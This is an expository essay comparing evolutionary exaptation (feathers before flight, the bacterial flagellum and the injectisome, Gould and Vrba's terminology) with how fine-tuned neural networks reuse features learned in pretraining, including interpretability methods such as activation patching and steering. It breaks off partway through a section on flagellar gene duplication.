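# Exaptation in evolution and the reuse of pretrained features in neural networks

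## What exaptation means, and what reuse means in a neural network

Exaptation is the use of a trait in a role that natural selection did not originally shape it for. Bone may be an example. One hypothesis is that the earliest vertebrates stored calcium phosphate in their skin for use in metabolism, and that bone came to support the body only much later. Biologists use the term "co-option" for the recruitment of an existing organ, gene or behaviour into a new role.

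Something similar seems to happen in artificial neural networks. Engineers commonly train a network first on a broad task, such as predicting text, and then on a narrower one. The second round starts from the network the first produced, so much of what the finished network does may reuse features it learned earlier. That possibility bears on what goals AI assistants end up with. A learned goal is a disposition, acquired in training, that steers behaviour towards some outcome across many situations. Training may build such goals mostly from concepts the network already had; the persona selection model makes a similar claim about the character of AI assistants. If so, the goals might be easier for researchers to interpret and might also change quickly, though neither is certain.

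### Darwin's sutures and the missing term

Mammals are born with unfused skull bones. The open sutures between the bones let the head squeeze through the birth canal, so some naturalists considered them an adaptation for birth. Darwin disagreed in 1859 because young birds and reptiles also have sutures, though they only have to climb out of an egg. He inferred that the sutures arose from "the laws of growth" and that mammals took advantage of them later.

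Change of function also gave Darwin's followers a reply to a standing objection. In 1871 the zoologist St George Mivart asked what use the first stages of a useful structure could be, since 5% of a wing is not enough to fly with. The reply is that the early stages had a different use. Feathers, for example, may have kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew. The modern argument from "irreducible complexity" descends from Mivart's objection.

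The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba thought biology had no word for a case like the sutures. In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) traced the gap to two rival uses of "adaptation". George Williams had reserved the word for features that selection built for their current role. Walter Bock applied it to any feature that now helps its bearer survive and reproduce, whatever its origin. The sutures are an adaptation by Bock's definition but not by Williams's. Gould and Vrba adopted Williams's definition, proposed "aptation" for Bock's broader class, and used "exaptation" for the features in that class that Williams's definition excludes.

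| History of the trait | Name of the trait | Name of its present use |
|---|---|---|
| Selection shaped it for its present role | Adaptation | Function |
| Selection shaped it for another role, and co-option followed | Exaptation | Effect |
| It arose as a by-product, and co-option followed | Exaptation | Effect |

A by-product is a trait that arose as a side effect, not because selection favoured it. In 1979, Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin called such traits spandrels, after the tapering spaces between arches that carry a dome. In St Mark's in Venice, those spaces hold mosaics of the evangelists. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould granted that the spaces serve this purpose wonderfully but denied that they could be called adapted to it.

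Gould and Vrba cared most about exaptations that began as by-products, and their main example shows how hard these are to establish. Female spotted hyenas have an enlarged clitoris and a false scrotum that look almost exactly like the male organs, and hyenas inspect each other's genitals when they meet. In 1972 the zoologist Hans Kruuk inferred that the female organs evolved for this greeting. Gould and Vrba proposed another history. Female spotted hyenas are larger than males and dominate them. Perhaps selection for size and dominance favoured high levels of male hormones, which enlarged the genitals as a side effect, and hyenas then came to use them in greeting. Measurements from 1979 fitted this proposal. Female spotted hyenas had as much of these hormones in their blood as males, while females of two related species had much less and lacked the unusual organs. But Gould and Vrba conceded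 that the same facts would fit the reverse order, with selection for the greeting coming first and dominance as the side effect. They criticized Kruuk for never considering that the organs might have begun as a by-product.

Before 1982, biologists used the word "preadaptation" for a trait that later took on a new role. Thanukos (2009), in *How the Adaptation Got its Start*, gives the usual complaint that the word suggests planning, as though early feathers were a first step towards flight. Gould and Vrba also objected on logical grounds. If an adaptation is a trait that selection built for its present role, a trait cannot be an adaptation to a different use that it only takes on later. The old word also left out by-products, which had not been adaptations to anything.

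A newly co-opted part seldom fits its new role well, and selection then modifies it. Gould and Vrba called these modifications secondary adaptations, and they expected any complex organ to be a mixture of exaptations and secondary adaptations.

### Whether the term marks anything

Many biologists never saw a need for the word "exaptation". The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1995 that nobody can separate exaptations from adaptations, because every exaptation presupposes an earlier adaptation. In *Exapting Exaptation* (2013), Larson, Stephens and colleagues concluded that if nearly every trait is a modified version of something once used differently, all adaptations are also exaptations and the term is redundant. They added that most traits serve several purposes at once, and the balance among these shifts over time, so there is often no moment when a trait switched roles. Greg Mayer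 made a similar argument on the blog Why Evolution Is True, in *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015). A penguin's flipper is a modified wing, and he thought "adaptive modification" was enough to describe it. Larson and colleagues also counted papers in evolutionary biology and found that "exaptation" and related terms had been becoming less common relative to "adaptation" since 1997.

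Even if almost every trait once had some other role, that history may still explain things that the present use does not. Giant water bugs in desert streams escape flash floods by crawling to high ground when heavy rain falls. According to Thanukos, this response to rain is probably older than their life in such streams, and originally sent the bugs to their seasonal breeding areas. Someone who knew only the present use would expect floods to trigger the response, whereas its history suggests that rain triggers it, and that it should fail when a storm breaks too far upstream for the bugs to feel the rain.

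Dennett's premise also fails for by-products, if there are any. *The Evolution of Exaptation, and How Exaptation Survived Dennett's Criticism* (Pievani and Sanguettoli, 2020) cites a simulation by Aditya Barve and Andreas Wagner as evidence that there are many. Barve and Wagner drew random sets of known biochemical reactions, requiring only that each set could sustain life on one given source of carbon. The sets could typically sustain life on several other sources too, although the simulation hadn't required it. This computer model showed a capacity for new uses, but it didn't show that such uses had occurred in evolution.

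Pievani and Sanguettoli list ordinary methods for telling exaptations from adaptations: comparing related species, modelling the mechanics, and studying how the part develops in the embryo. Gould and Vrba had said that a fossil of a small running dinosaur with feathers would settle the question for feathers, and palaeontologists have since found many.

Only the complaint about sharp switches holds up, and it is a reason to treat exaptation as a relation between a part, a role and a history rather than a kind of part. For example, the same bone can be an adaptation for storage and an exaptation for support.

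Larson and colleagues proposed reserving "exaptation" for cases where someone deliberately gives a thing a new function, as engineers did when they used the radar magnetron to heat food. Network training fits this definition only partly, because people deliberately choose the new task but an automatic procedure selects which old parts will serve it.

### Search by small steps

That procedure needs some explanation. A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs x by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products and an offset b, and passes the sum through a fixed curve f:

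y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

To train the network, engineers define a loss L, a single number that is large when the outputs are far from the wanted ones. They start from small random weights and apply one rule over and over:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The gradient ∇L(w) gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η sets how far. For example, if a single weight is 0 and the loss is (w − 3)², the gradient is −6. With η = 0.1, the weight moves to 0.6 and the loss drops from 9 to 5.76.

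*Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) compares the loss to the fitness landscape of evolutionary theory, except that populations move up the fitness landscape while networks move down the loss. Mutations occur whether or not they would help, and selection sorts them across a population, whereas gradient descent calculates a direction for all the weights of one network at once. Neither process depends on future usefulness. Selection keeps variants that do well now, and the gradient is calculated from the current loss, without information about later tasks.

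Suppose an ability needs five parts working together, and the first four bring no benefit without the fifth. Neither evolution nor neural network training has a systematic way to assemble them, though useless variants may persist by chance for a while. The ability is much more likely to arise if four of the parts already exist for other reasons. Co-option therefore matters to any search by small steps, because it supplies starting points that the search could not have built for the purpose.

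Evolution has no foresight, but companies train networks on text because they expect to use them for other tasks. "Preadaptation", which suggests foresight, would therefore be a less misleading word for such a network than it was for a feather. But the companies' foresight extends only to the choice of data and loss. No engineer specifies the internal parts, and no gradient step during text prediction favours a part because an assistant will need it.

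### Training a language model twice

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, the loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Pretraining produces the base model. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes the problem in the next phase as how to teach the model something specific, such as following instructions, without wiping out its general abilities.

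Post-training covers everything that turns a base model into an assistant. Part of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, often with example answers to imitate. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces the practice of pretraining and then fine-tuning back to image recognition, and notes that a second variety of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, is increasingly common. Reinforcement learning uses feedback instead of example answers. The model produces an answer, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

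Either kind of reuse can damage what the network had already learned. Erden and Faltings explain that when the loss comes entirely from the new task, no part of the gradient favors keeping the old skill, so training can change the weights that supported it. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when a network loses an earlier skill this way.

Fine-tuning every weight is also expensive, and a popular shortcut is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Engineers freeze each weight matrix W and train only an addition to it,

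W + BA

where B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds almost 17 million numbers. With eight columns in B and eight rows in A, the addition takes about 65,000.

### Parts of a network, and ways to test them

Researchers need to define a part before they can ask whether fine-tuning reuses old ones. Single units make poor parts because many respond to several unrelated things, so most current work starts from the activations instead. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and the token's activations at each layer form a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of those lists. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the property is present.

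Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. For instance, a head might find the last place the current word occurred and bring forward whatever followed it. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

Features do not come labelled, so researchers need tools to find them. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, with a penalty for using more than a few at a time. Researchers then look at which texts activate a given direction and guess at its meaning. The guess may be wrong, and a dictionary of a different size can divide the same activations differently, so the result needs a causal test.

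Activation patching tests whether a component of a network matters for a task. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A researcher records the output of one attention head when the sentence is about Italy, then inserts that output into the run about France. If the answer changes to "Rome", the head carries the information about the country. If nothing happens, the head probably does not matter for this task, or other heads compensate for the change. Because large models have many components, researchers often use gradients to estimate the effects instead of running every swap, a method called attribution patching.

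*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) used attribution patching on fine-tuned models and found that the important components were concentrated in particular layers, which were mostly not the ones that fine-tuning had changed most. A large change in one part of a network is therefore weak evidence that this part is responsible for the new behavior.

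Steering is a more direct intervention that leaves the weights unchanged. The researcher adds a fixed direction to the activations, or removes one, and checks whether the model's behaviour shifts, for example towards French or flattery.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) connects steering with fine-tuning, and gives some of the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can work by reusing what a model already computes. Gröger, Wen and Brbić froze 18 language models and trained only one vector per layer, which they added to the activations in the same way for every input. Across 17 tests of reasoning and knowledge, the untouched models averaged 62.0% correct, compared with 74.5% with low-rank adapters and 74.6% with the constant vectors. On one model, the vectors had about 40,000 trained numbers, compared with 9.2 million for the adapter. Because the vectors are the same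 for every question, any difference between answers must come from the frozen model's own computation.

Two results in the same work limit the conclusion. When Gröger and colleagues took trained low-rank adapters and kept only the part of their effect that was constant across inputs, 85% of the improvement on the tests survived. The figure was 74% on an arbitrary cipher and a lookup table, which could not have appeared in pretraining. The base model could already use a table, but fine-tuning had to supply the entries. When they removed only the constant part, 61% of the improvement on the tests remained, so a constant shift is often enough but is not the only way to produce the improvement.

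### The published comparison with continual learning

Biologists have also drawn this parallel. In *Implications From the Analogous Relationship Between Evolutionary and Learning Processes*, Leong, Imaizumi and colleagues (2025) compare exaptation to continual learning, the effort to teach a network new tasks without making it forget old ones. Birds gained flight feathers and kept down for warmth. In beetles, genes that had built the external skeleton helped turn one pair of wings into hard covers, and beetles still fly with the other pair. They suggest that a well-designed network similarly adds new skills while keeping those it has.

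Leong and colleagues compare only outcomes. They name no feature, head or circuit that had one role and took on another, and without one it is hard to say what the network's counterpart of the feather would be. Keeping an old skill also differs from reusing an old part. A network could learn a second task with entirely new units and forget nothing, which would be perfect continual learning but not exaptation. It could also use an old circuit for a new task and lose the old skill, which would still fit Gould and Vrba's definition because they do not require the original role to continue.

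A further difficulty with the bird example is that a bird keeps both roles because it grows many feathers and can build them differently in different places, whereas a network has one set of weights. Whether a network holds anything like spare copies has to be tested by experiment. Leong and colleagues add other cautions, chiefly that training has a target while evolution has none, and that engineers use many devices with no counterpart in nature.

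### Four questions for every case

If a trained network learns a new task faster than a fresh one, that does not necessarily mean it is reusing what it learned before. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) took small networks that had learned clock-style addition and trained them on a different operation. The best of them needed 640 passes through the data, compared with 1,410 for a new network. But much of the advantage came from units that addition had left almost unused, which looks more like spare capacity than co-option. In another test, the networks already trained on addition were slower than a new one, needing at least 1,800 passes compared with 1,200.

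Each case, biological or artificial, therefore has to answer for the part itself:

1. What did the part do before? For animals the evidence is indirect and comes from fossils, living relatives and embryos. Anyone who has saved the base model can simply run it, an advantage no palaeontologist has.

2. What changed? It may be the part, or only the time and place at which it acts, or what it connects to. Gröger and colleagues' constant vectors are an extreme example, since no weight in the model moved.

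3. Did the old role survive? Bone still stores minerals, and holds about 90% of the phosphorus in a human body. In a network the test is to try the old task again after fine-tuning, and to check by patching that the same part still does it.

4. What limits came with the part? Thanukos points out that a structure with a history elsewhere may never fit its new role perfectly. The slow learners of the addition experiment suggest that a network's past can get in the way too, though slowness alone does not identify the part responsible.

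## Feathers before flight

Naturalists once assumed that birds, feathers and flight originated together. Feather impressions around the skeleton of *Archaeopteryx* were enough to convince them that it was the earliest known bird. Over the past three decades, however, palaeontologists have found feathers on many dinosaurs that could not fly, mostly in Early Cretaceous rocks in China. Feathers therefore evolved before flight and are an exaptation for it, though their earlier function is much harder to establish.

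### Four stages

*The origin and early evolution of feathers* (Xu and Barrett, 2025) describes four stages of feather evolution in theropods, the mostly meat-eating, two-legged dinosaurs from which birds descend. The order of the stages comes from the family tree, not from the ages of the rocks. *Yutyrannus*, a relative of *Tyrannosaurus*, had simple filaments but lived well after *Archaeopteryx*, which already had flight feathers.

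The simplest feathers were single unbranched filaments, and the earliest-branching theropod with them is *Sciurumimus*. Xu and Barrett think these filaments served for insulation, camouflage or display, possibly all three. One computer model suggests that the small early theropod *Coelophysis* may have needed filaments to keep warm, though nobody has found any on its fossils. The evidence for display comes from fossils of *Sciurumimus*, which had a crest of feathers along its tail, and *Yutyrannus*, whose filaments were so broad that they were probably ornaments. Xu and Barrett cite no separate evidence for camouflage.

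Branched feathers came next, for example in *Sinosauropteryx*. They looked something like the down of living birds, so they could have held in warmth. The fossil feathers also contain what look like granules of a yellowish to reddish-brown pigment, though nobody has confirmed this chemically. Colour is equally consistent with display and camouflage.

In the third stage, feathers had a vane, the flat blade on either side of a central shaft, and the two sides were equally wide. *Caudipteryx* had small fans of these feathers on its forelimbs and at the tip of its tail. The forelimb fans, or proto-wings, were too small for powered flight. The variety of pigment granules increased at about this point on the evolutionary tree, which may mean that display became more important, but could also reflect a change in physiology. Talori, Liu and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Winged forelimbs of the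 small theropod dinosaur Caudipteryx could have generated small aerodynamic forces* that the proto-wings could have produced weak aerodynamic forces while the animal ran.

Asymmetrical vanes, with one side narrower than the other, evolved last. Living birds have them on their flight feathers, so the case for flight is strongest at this stage. *Microraptor* had them even on its feet. According to Science News' *Hind wings gave four-winged dino flight control*, Luis Chiappe, Michael Habib and their co-workers calculated that the hind feathers would have made it more agile whether it flapped or only glided. Another microraptor, *Norellraptor*, could probably fly too. Cockerill (2026) writes in *Discovery of Exquisite Feathered Dinosaur in China Could Rewrite The Evolution of Flight* that it disrupts the accepted account of how birds evolved flight.

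Xu and Barrett think flight may have begun before asymmetrical vanes evolved, at about the point when symmetrical vanes appeared, because long, robust arms and larger visual regions of the brain appeared then too. If so, vanes and flight may have arisen close together, and the flightless *Caudipteryx* would be weaker evidence about what the first vanes were for. We can therefore be more confident that filaments preceded flight than that vanes did.

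Embryos give some independent support for the order of the stages. As a feather's branches form, a gene called Sonic hedgehog is active in long stripes along it. *In vivo sonic hedgehog pathway antagonism temporarily results in ancestral proto-feather-like structures* (Cooper and Milinkovitch, 2025) reports that blocking this signal in chicken embryos temporarily produced structures resembling the earliest feathers. Evolution may therefore have produced new kinds of feather by changing where existing genes were active. The experiment did not test what advantage the branches gave.

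### Pigment in a pterosaur

Pterosaurs were flying reptiles related to dinosaurs. Their wings were membranes of skin, but some also had short filaments, too small and simple to help in flight. The main evidence that the filaments had a role in display comes from melanosomes, the granules in which cells store the pigment melanin. In living birds, the shape of these granules varies with the colour of the feather. Earlier pterosaur fossils had only rounded granules, like those in reptile skin, which suggested that the filaments varied little in colour and served mainly for warmth.

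Cincotta, Nicolaï and colleagues (2022), in *Pterosaur melanosomes support signalling functions for early feathers*, measured 2,994 melanosomes from part of a skull of *Tupandactylus*, a crested pterosaur from Brazil. Those in the unbranched filaments were long and thin, averaging 848 by 255 nanometres. Those in the branched filaments were rounder, averaging 794 by 303, and those in the skin at the top of the crest were the roundest, at 649 by 400. Palaeontologists had previously seen such differences between skin and types of feather only in theropods, including birds. The team inferred that pterosaurs could vary the colour of their feathers, and that visual signalling with feathers is therefore ancient.

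The measurements are good evidence that the animal could produce different colours, but they do not show that other animals responded to those colours. Cincotta and colleagues mention changes in metabolism and immunity as other possible causes of the new granule shapes.

Inferring colour from such granules is also contentious. According to *Chemical characterization of pterosaur melanin challenges color inferences in extinct animals* (2019), bacteria can resemble melanosomes, so small bodies in a fossil do not prove that pigment has survived. In September 2026, Rossi and McNamara, who had also worked on the *Tupandactylus* study, rejected another team's claim to have worked out the colour pattern of a long-necked dinosaur. In *The colour of sauropod skin*, they cited problems with the samples, measurements and analysis. Researchers still make specific claims about colour. Brown (2026), in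 *Some pterosaurs may have boasted bold iridescence*, reports an analysis suggesting that one species shimmered in green and magenta.

### Showing dinosaurs to a living animal

For the 2026 preprint *Display functions of dinosaur proto-wings before powered flight*, Park, Son and colleagues made computer animations of early dinosaurs with vaned feathers and measured how a well-studied visual pathway in a living animal responded. Proto-wings and feathered tails made the displays more effective across a range of movements that the dinosaurs' anatomy would have allowed. They concluded that vaned feathers were first used for several kinds of signalling and later "exapted" for aerodynamic use. Science News' *If wings came before flight, what were they for?* describes the result as a sign that early wings helped dinosaurs hunt.

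The hunting idea comes from living birds that flash their wings or tails to startle hidden insects and then chase them. Most of the same team had tested it earlier in *Escape behaviors in prey and the evolution of pennaceous plumage in dinosaurs* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2024). They placed a robot modelled on *Caudipteryx* in front of grasshoppers in their natural habitat. At 35 centimetres, 27 of 30 grasshoppers fled when the robot opened and folded its proto-wings, compared with 7 of 20 when it only folded them. In other trials, grasshoppers fled more often if the proto-wings had white patches or if the tail carried a large fan of feathers. The team also showed animations to three grasshoppers while recording from neurons that detect approaching objects and help trigger the escape jump. These neurons reached higher firing rates when the animated dinosaur had proto-wings.

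A grasshopper's reaction can show that a proposed use was feasible, but not that dinosaurs hunted this way. If the grasshoppers had ignored the robot, that would have counted against the idea. Park and colleagues say their argument rests on an analogy with living birds. They also note that any enlargement of the forelimbs, including a skin membrane, would help to startle prey, so the result does not favour feathers in particular. The result is also poor evidence about courtship, since a mate's visual system would have been very different from a grasshopper's.

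Even if dinosaurs startled insects with their feathers, that may not be why the feathers evolved. Gould and Vrba drew this distinction between an effect and a function. Park and colleagues compare their own idea with nine others, including gliding, shading eggs and leaping after prey, and accept that the feathers may have first evolved for some purpose other than finding food.

### Two dates for the first feathers

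Palaeontologists also disagree about when feathers began. Some put their origin about 245 million years ago, in an ancestor shared by dinosaurs and pterosaurs, which would make pterosaur filaments true feathers. Others put it tens of millions of years later, in Early Jurassic theropods. On that view, pterosaurs and some plant-eating dinosaurs evolved filaments separately.

According to Xu and Barrett, the early date requires explaining why so many lineages lost their feathers, including the long-necked dinosaurs, many other plant-eaters and perhaps some pterosaurs. Larger bodies or a different physiology might account for the losses. The late date requires explaining why several lineages evolved such similar filaments at different times. They may have inherited the same genetic machinery for growing filaments without inheriting the filaments themselves, which would be a case of deep homology.

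Fossils have not settled the question because few rocks from the Middle Triassic to the Early Jurassic preserve skin. Filaments are also easy to miss. Palaeontologists have found them on only one of the hundreds of well-preserved specimens of *Psittacosaurus*, a small plant-eating dinosaur.

Statistical reconstructions conflict. The reconstruction by Cincotta and colleagues favoured the early date, but in *Estimating Ancestral States of Complex Characters* (2025), only seven of the 63 tested combinations of model and family tree placed feathers in the common ancestor of dinosaurs and pterosaurs. The best-supported models implied at least three separate origins and that the filaments that led to bird feathers appeared between 190 and 212 million years ago.

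Part of the dispute is about what counts as a feather. Modern feathers grow from follicles, but the earliest ones may not have. The bristles of a wild turkey's "beard" are branched and contain feather proteins but have no follicle, so biologists do not count them as true feathers. A definition that requires follicles might therefore exclude the structures from which feathers evolved.

*Mirasaura*, a small reptile that lived in what is now France about 247 million years ago, weakens one argument for the early date. In *Triassic diapsid shows early diversification of skin appendages in reptiles* (2025), Spiekman, Foth and colleagues describe a tall crest of long outgrowths along its back. The melanosomes in the crest match those of feathers, not those of reptile skin or mammal hair. But *Mirasaura* was not closely related to dinosaurs or pterosaurs, and the team concluded from this and from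 the form of the outgrowths that they were not feathers. The outgrowths are 70 million years older than the oldest fossil feathers, according to University College Cork's statement *A new Triassic “wonder reptile” challenges ideas of skin and feather evolution* (2025).

Cincotta and colleagues had used the shapes of the pterosaur's melanosomes as further support for calling its filaments feathers. *Mirasaura* shows that feather-like melanosomes can occur in other structures, which weakens that support. The palaeontologists Rossi and McNamara, who worked on the fossil, say in *A mysterious fossil and the evolution of skin and feathers* that the genetic basis for complex skin outgrowths probably arose more than 300 million years ago. If they are right, several separate origins of filaments would be less surprising.

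Whichever date is correct for the origin of feathers, scales persisted after feathers evolved. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Cellular structure of dinosaur scales reveals retention of reptile-type skin*, examined scaly skin from the torso of a *Psittacosaurus*, a dinosaur that had featherlike filaments only on its tail. The skin had the same layered structure as the skin of living reptiles. They infer that birdlike skin developed only where filaments grew, while the rest of the body kept reptile-type skin and the protection it gave.

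### Why the order of functions is uncertain

It is plausible that feathers evolved for insulation, then display, then flight, but the evidence for the first step is thin. PBS's *Did these feathered wings evolve to be scary?* gives a version of this popular account in which the first fuzz was primarily for warmth and possibly for display. Since *Sciurumimus* already had a crest, no known theropod fossil clearly comes from a time when feathers served only for warmth. The case for insulation rests largely on models and on comparison with fur and down.

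*Mirasaura* is a little evidence in the other direction. According to Nature Asia (2025), Spiekman and colleagues ruled out flight and camouflage as uses of the crest and suggested that it served as a signal or deterred predators. So at least one early skin outgrowth, though not a feather, may have begun as a display. The pterosaur pigments are relevant to the first use of feathers only if the early date is right.

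Feathers may have had multiple functions at each stage of their evolution. Living birds use them for at least 26, according to *The feather’s multi-functional structure across nano to macro scales inspires hierarchical design* (2025), and early feathers probably had more than one too. Some biologists are more confident than this evidence allows. For example, *Pigment contribution to feather mass depends on melanin form and is restricted* (2025) presents it as settled that the first branched, flat feathers evolved for visual communication.

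These points make feathers a weak example of one known function replacing another, but they don't undermine the claim that flight co-opted feathers, which requires only that feathers came before flight.

### Fossils and checkpoints

A neural network can leave a much better record, because engineers can save checkpoints, copies of all its weights at particular moments in training. A researcher can load an old checkpoint, run it, switch off a component and measure how much the loss rises. This is close to a direct test of whether the component was useful at the time. A grasshopper's jump is at best a distant substitute for measuring how a feather affected a dinosaur's survival and reproduction.

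In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, argues that researchers neglect this record and criticizes methods that examine only the finished network. A pattern that looks important in the finished network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because the network used it earlier in training but no longer does. This could easily happen in language models, because they first learn simple statistics of short word sequences and only later more complex linguistic patterns.

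In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra gives an example from image recognition. Some networks develop neurons that respond strongly to only one class of image, such as cats. Networks performed better when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, even though the neurons may seem necessary for recognizing cats. Saphra suggests that the neurons may be left over from early training and may even hold the network back.

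This result shows that the network does not need the neurons, but it does not show that they are vestigial. A vestige was once useful, whereas these neurons might have been by-products from the start. Switching them off at an early checkpoint would help to distinguish these cases, because performance should drop if they were useful then.

Checkpoints can also show whether a structure and an ability arise together. Saphra describes a language model, trained to fill in missing words, that began to improve quickly at difficult grammar immediately after it developed one type of internal structure. This timing suggests a connection, but Saphra accepts that causal claims still need interventions. Researchers can also train the same network several times from different random starting weights and check whether the structure and the ability vary together, whereas evolution happened only once.

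But an intervention such as switching off a neuron can put the network into a state it never encountered in training, and the resulting errors may reveal little about what the neuron normally does. Saphra advises repeating any analysis of a finished network on several earlier checkpoints. Some language models, such as the Pythia series, come with public checkpoints for this purpose. Companies that give outsiders any access to a model's internals rarely include intermediate checkpoints, and outsiders even more rarely see more than one training run of a large model.

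## The bacterial flagellum and the type III secretion system

The bacterial flagellum is a rotating tail that many bacteria use to swim. Its early stages are harder to explain than those of the feather, which could have held in warmth even as a simple filament. A cell needs dozens of different proteins to build a flagellum, and losing any one of about half of them leaves it unable to swim. Advocates of intelligent design have therefore made the flagellum their standard example of a structure that they say could not have evolved in small steps.

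### Two machines with the same export system

A flagellum has a motor in the cell's outer layers and a long filament outside the cell. A rod acts as the drive shaft between the motor and a flexible joint called the hook, which connects to the filament. *The connection between Darwin's finches and bacterial flagellar motors* compares the spinning filament to a propeller. The motor runs on a flow of ions, usually hydrogen ions, through channels in the inner membrane. As the ions pass, the channels push against the rotor.

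Another part, the export apparatus, builds most of what lies outside the cell. It sits at the base of the flagellum and feeds proteins into a narrow channel that runs up through the rod, hook and filament. The rod proteins go first, then the hook proteins, and then about 20,000 copies of flagellin, the protein of the filament. Each copy travels up the channel and attaches at the far end. An ATPase, an enzyme powered by the cell's fuel molecule ATP, helps unfold the proteins for export. Biologists call this kind of export machinery a type III secretion system.

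Some bacteria have another machine, the injectisome, with the same kind of export apparatus as the flagellum. *Salmonella* and *Yersinia*, for example, use it to push proteins into the cells of the animals they infect. It has no motor, and in place of a hook and filament it has a needle with a special tip. Other proteins open a pore in the host cell's membrane. Abby and Rocha (2012), in *The Non-Flagellar Type III Secretion System Evolved from the Bacterial Flagellum*, say the injectisome contains 15 to 25 different proteins. They add that nobody is certain the delivered proteins travel through the needle, which may only sense contact with the host.

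Nine of the 13 proteins found in nearly all injectisomes have clear relatives in the flagellum. The resemblance is closest at the centre of the export apparatus, where *The Structure of an Injectisome Export Gate Demonstrates Conservation of Architecture* (Johnson, Kuhlen and colleagues, 2019) reports the same core structure in both machines. The flagellum also contains a type III secretion system, but many writers use the term for the injectisome alone, which makes the older arguments confusing.

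### Behe's argument

In *Darwin's Black Box* (1996), the biochemist Michael Behe called a system irreducibly complex if it has several interacting parts and stops working when any one of them is missing. The flagellum was one of his main examples. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The flagellum does not work if any of its core parts is missing.
2. Natural selection preserves a part only if the part is useful at the time.
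3. A part of the flagellum is useful only as part of a working flagellum.
4. So selection could not have preserved any of the parts until all of them were present.
5. It is far too improbable that all of them appeared together by chance.
6. Therefore the flagellum did not evolve by natural selection in small steps.

Co-option contradicts the third premise. The first premise describes the finished machine, but a part that is indispensable to it may have had a different function before the machine existed. Behe did not claim to rule out such indirect routes, but he thought they became much less likely as the number of parts grew. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many of the parts could have had an earlier function.

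Some of Behe's supporters have defended the first premise instead. In *Evolution of the Bacterial Flagellum*, a letter to the magazine *Microbe*, Javor (2007) complained that biologists had not shown that the flagellum could function without its full set of 40 or so proteins. But if the flagellum evolved by co-option, an incomplete set of those proteins never had to propel a cell.

### Where the proteins have relatives

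The microbiologist Scott Minnich made a better objection in his expert report for the 2005 trial over teaching intelligent design in Dover, Pennsylvania. He accepted that the flagellum shares about ten proteins with the injectisome, but said the other thirty occur in no other living system. If so, they could not have been co-opted from another system.

Mark Pallen and Nicholas Matzke checked this in 2006 by searching for proteins related to 42 flagellar proteins. Two proteins are related if their genes descend from one ancestral gene, which biologists usually infer from similar sequences. Matzke reproduced the results in a 2006 blog post on The Panda's Thumb, *Flagellum evolution in Nature Reviews Microbiology*. Only 15 of the 42 had no known relatives, so Minnich was clearly wrong about the thirty. Some proteins were also dispensable, including two that a bacterium can lose and still swim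 normally. Pallen and Matzke listed 23 as indispensable, and only two of those had no known relatives.

The number two makes the case for co-option look stronger than it is, however, because it matters where the relatives are. The 23 indispensable proteins divide up like this:

| Where Pallen and Matzke found relatives | Proteins | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2 | Cap that helps build the hook |
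| Only elsewhere in the flagellum | 7 | Rod and hook proteins |
| In the injectisome, and for some also in the flagellum | 10 | Most of the export apparatus |
| In some other system | 4 | Ion channels of the motor, export ATPase |

If a flagellar protein is related to another protein in the flagellum, this suggests that a gene was copied, not that it once had a different use. A relative in the injectisome is evidence of an earlier use only if the injectisome is older than the flagellum. Setting aside both groups leaves four proteins, and the evidence for one of them was weak. Other relatives may exist but have changed too much for a search to detect.

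The same difficulty affects the list of indispensable proteins. Pallen and Matzke did not count FliO, a protein of the export apparatus, as indispensable because they could not detect it in some bacteria. Andrianova, Dobbins and colleagues (2025) showed in *FliO is an evolutionarily conserved yet diversified core component* that it is a core part whose sequence varies so much that earlier surveys missed it. FliO would then be a third core protein for which the 2006 list gives no relatives.

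The motor is the best case for co-option from another system. In *Evolution and structural diversity of the MotAB stator*, Puente-Lelievre, Ridone and colleagues (2025) collected 379 versions of one of the two proteins that form the motor's ion channels, from 205 bacterial genomes. Of these, 107 were flagellar, and the other 272 included proteins that use the same flow of ions for other tasks, such as taking up iron or maintaining the outer membrane. All the flagellar versions formed a single branch of the family tree.

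The flagellar versions also have an enlarged region that pushes against the rotor. When Puente-Lelievre and colleagues deleted pieces of this region in *E. coli*, none of the eight altered versions let the cells swim. They infer that general-purpose ion channels came first and that some later became specialized for turning a rotor. In Gould and Vrba's terms, the channel would be an exaptation and the enlarged region a secondary adaptation. The inference is plausible, but a tree with two main branches does not by itself show which use is older, and the deletions show only that *E. coli* now needs the region to swim.

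### One ancestral gene or several

New parts of the flagellum can also come from copies of its own genes. When a cell accidentally duplicates a gene, one copy can keep the old role while the other changes. In 2007 Renyi Liu and Howard Ochman identified 24 core genes that they thought were present in the ancestor of all flagellated bacteria. They concluded that all 24 arose by duplication from a few ancestral genes, or even a single one, because the sequence of each core protein matched at least one of the others more closely than expected by chance.

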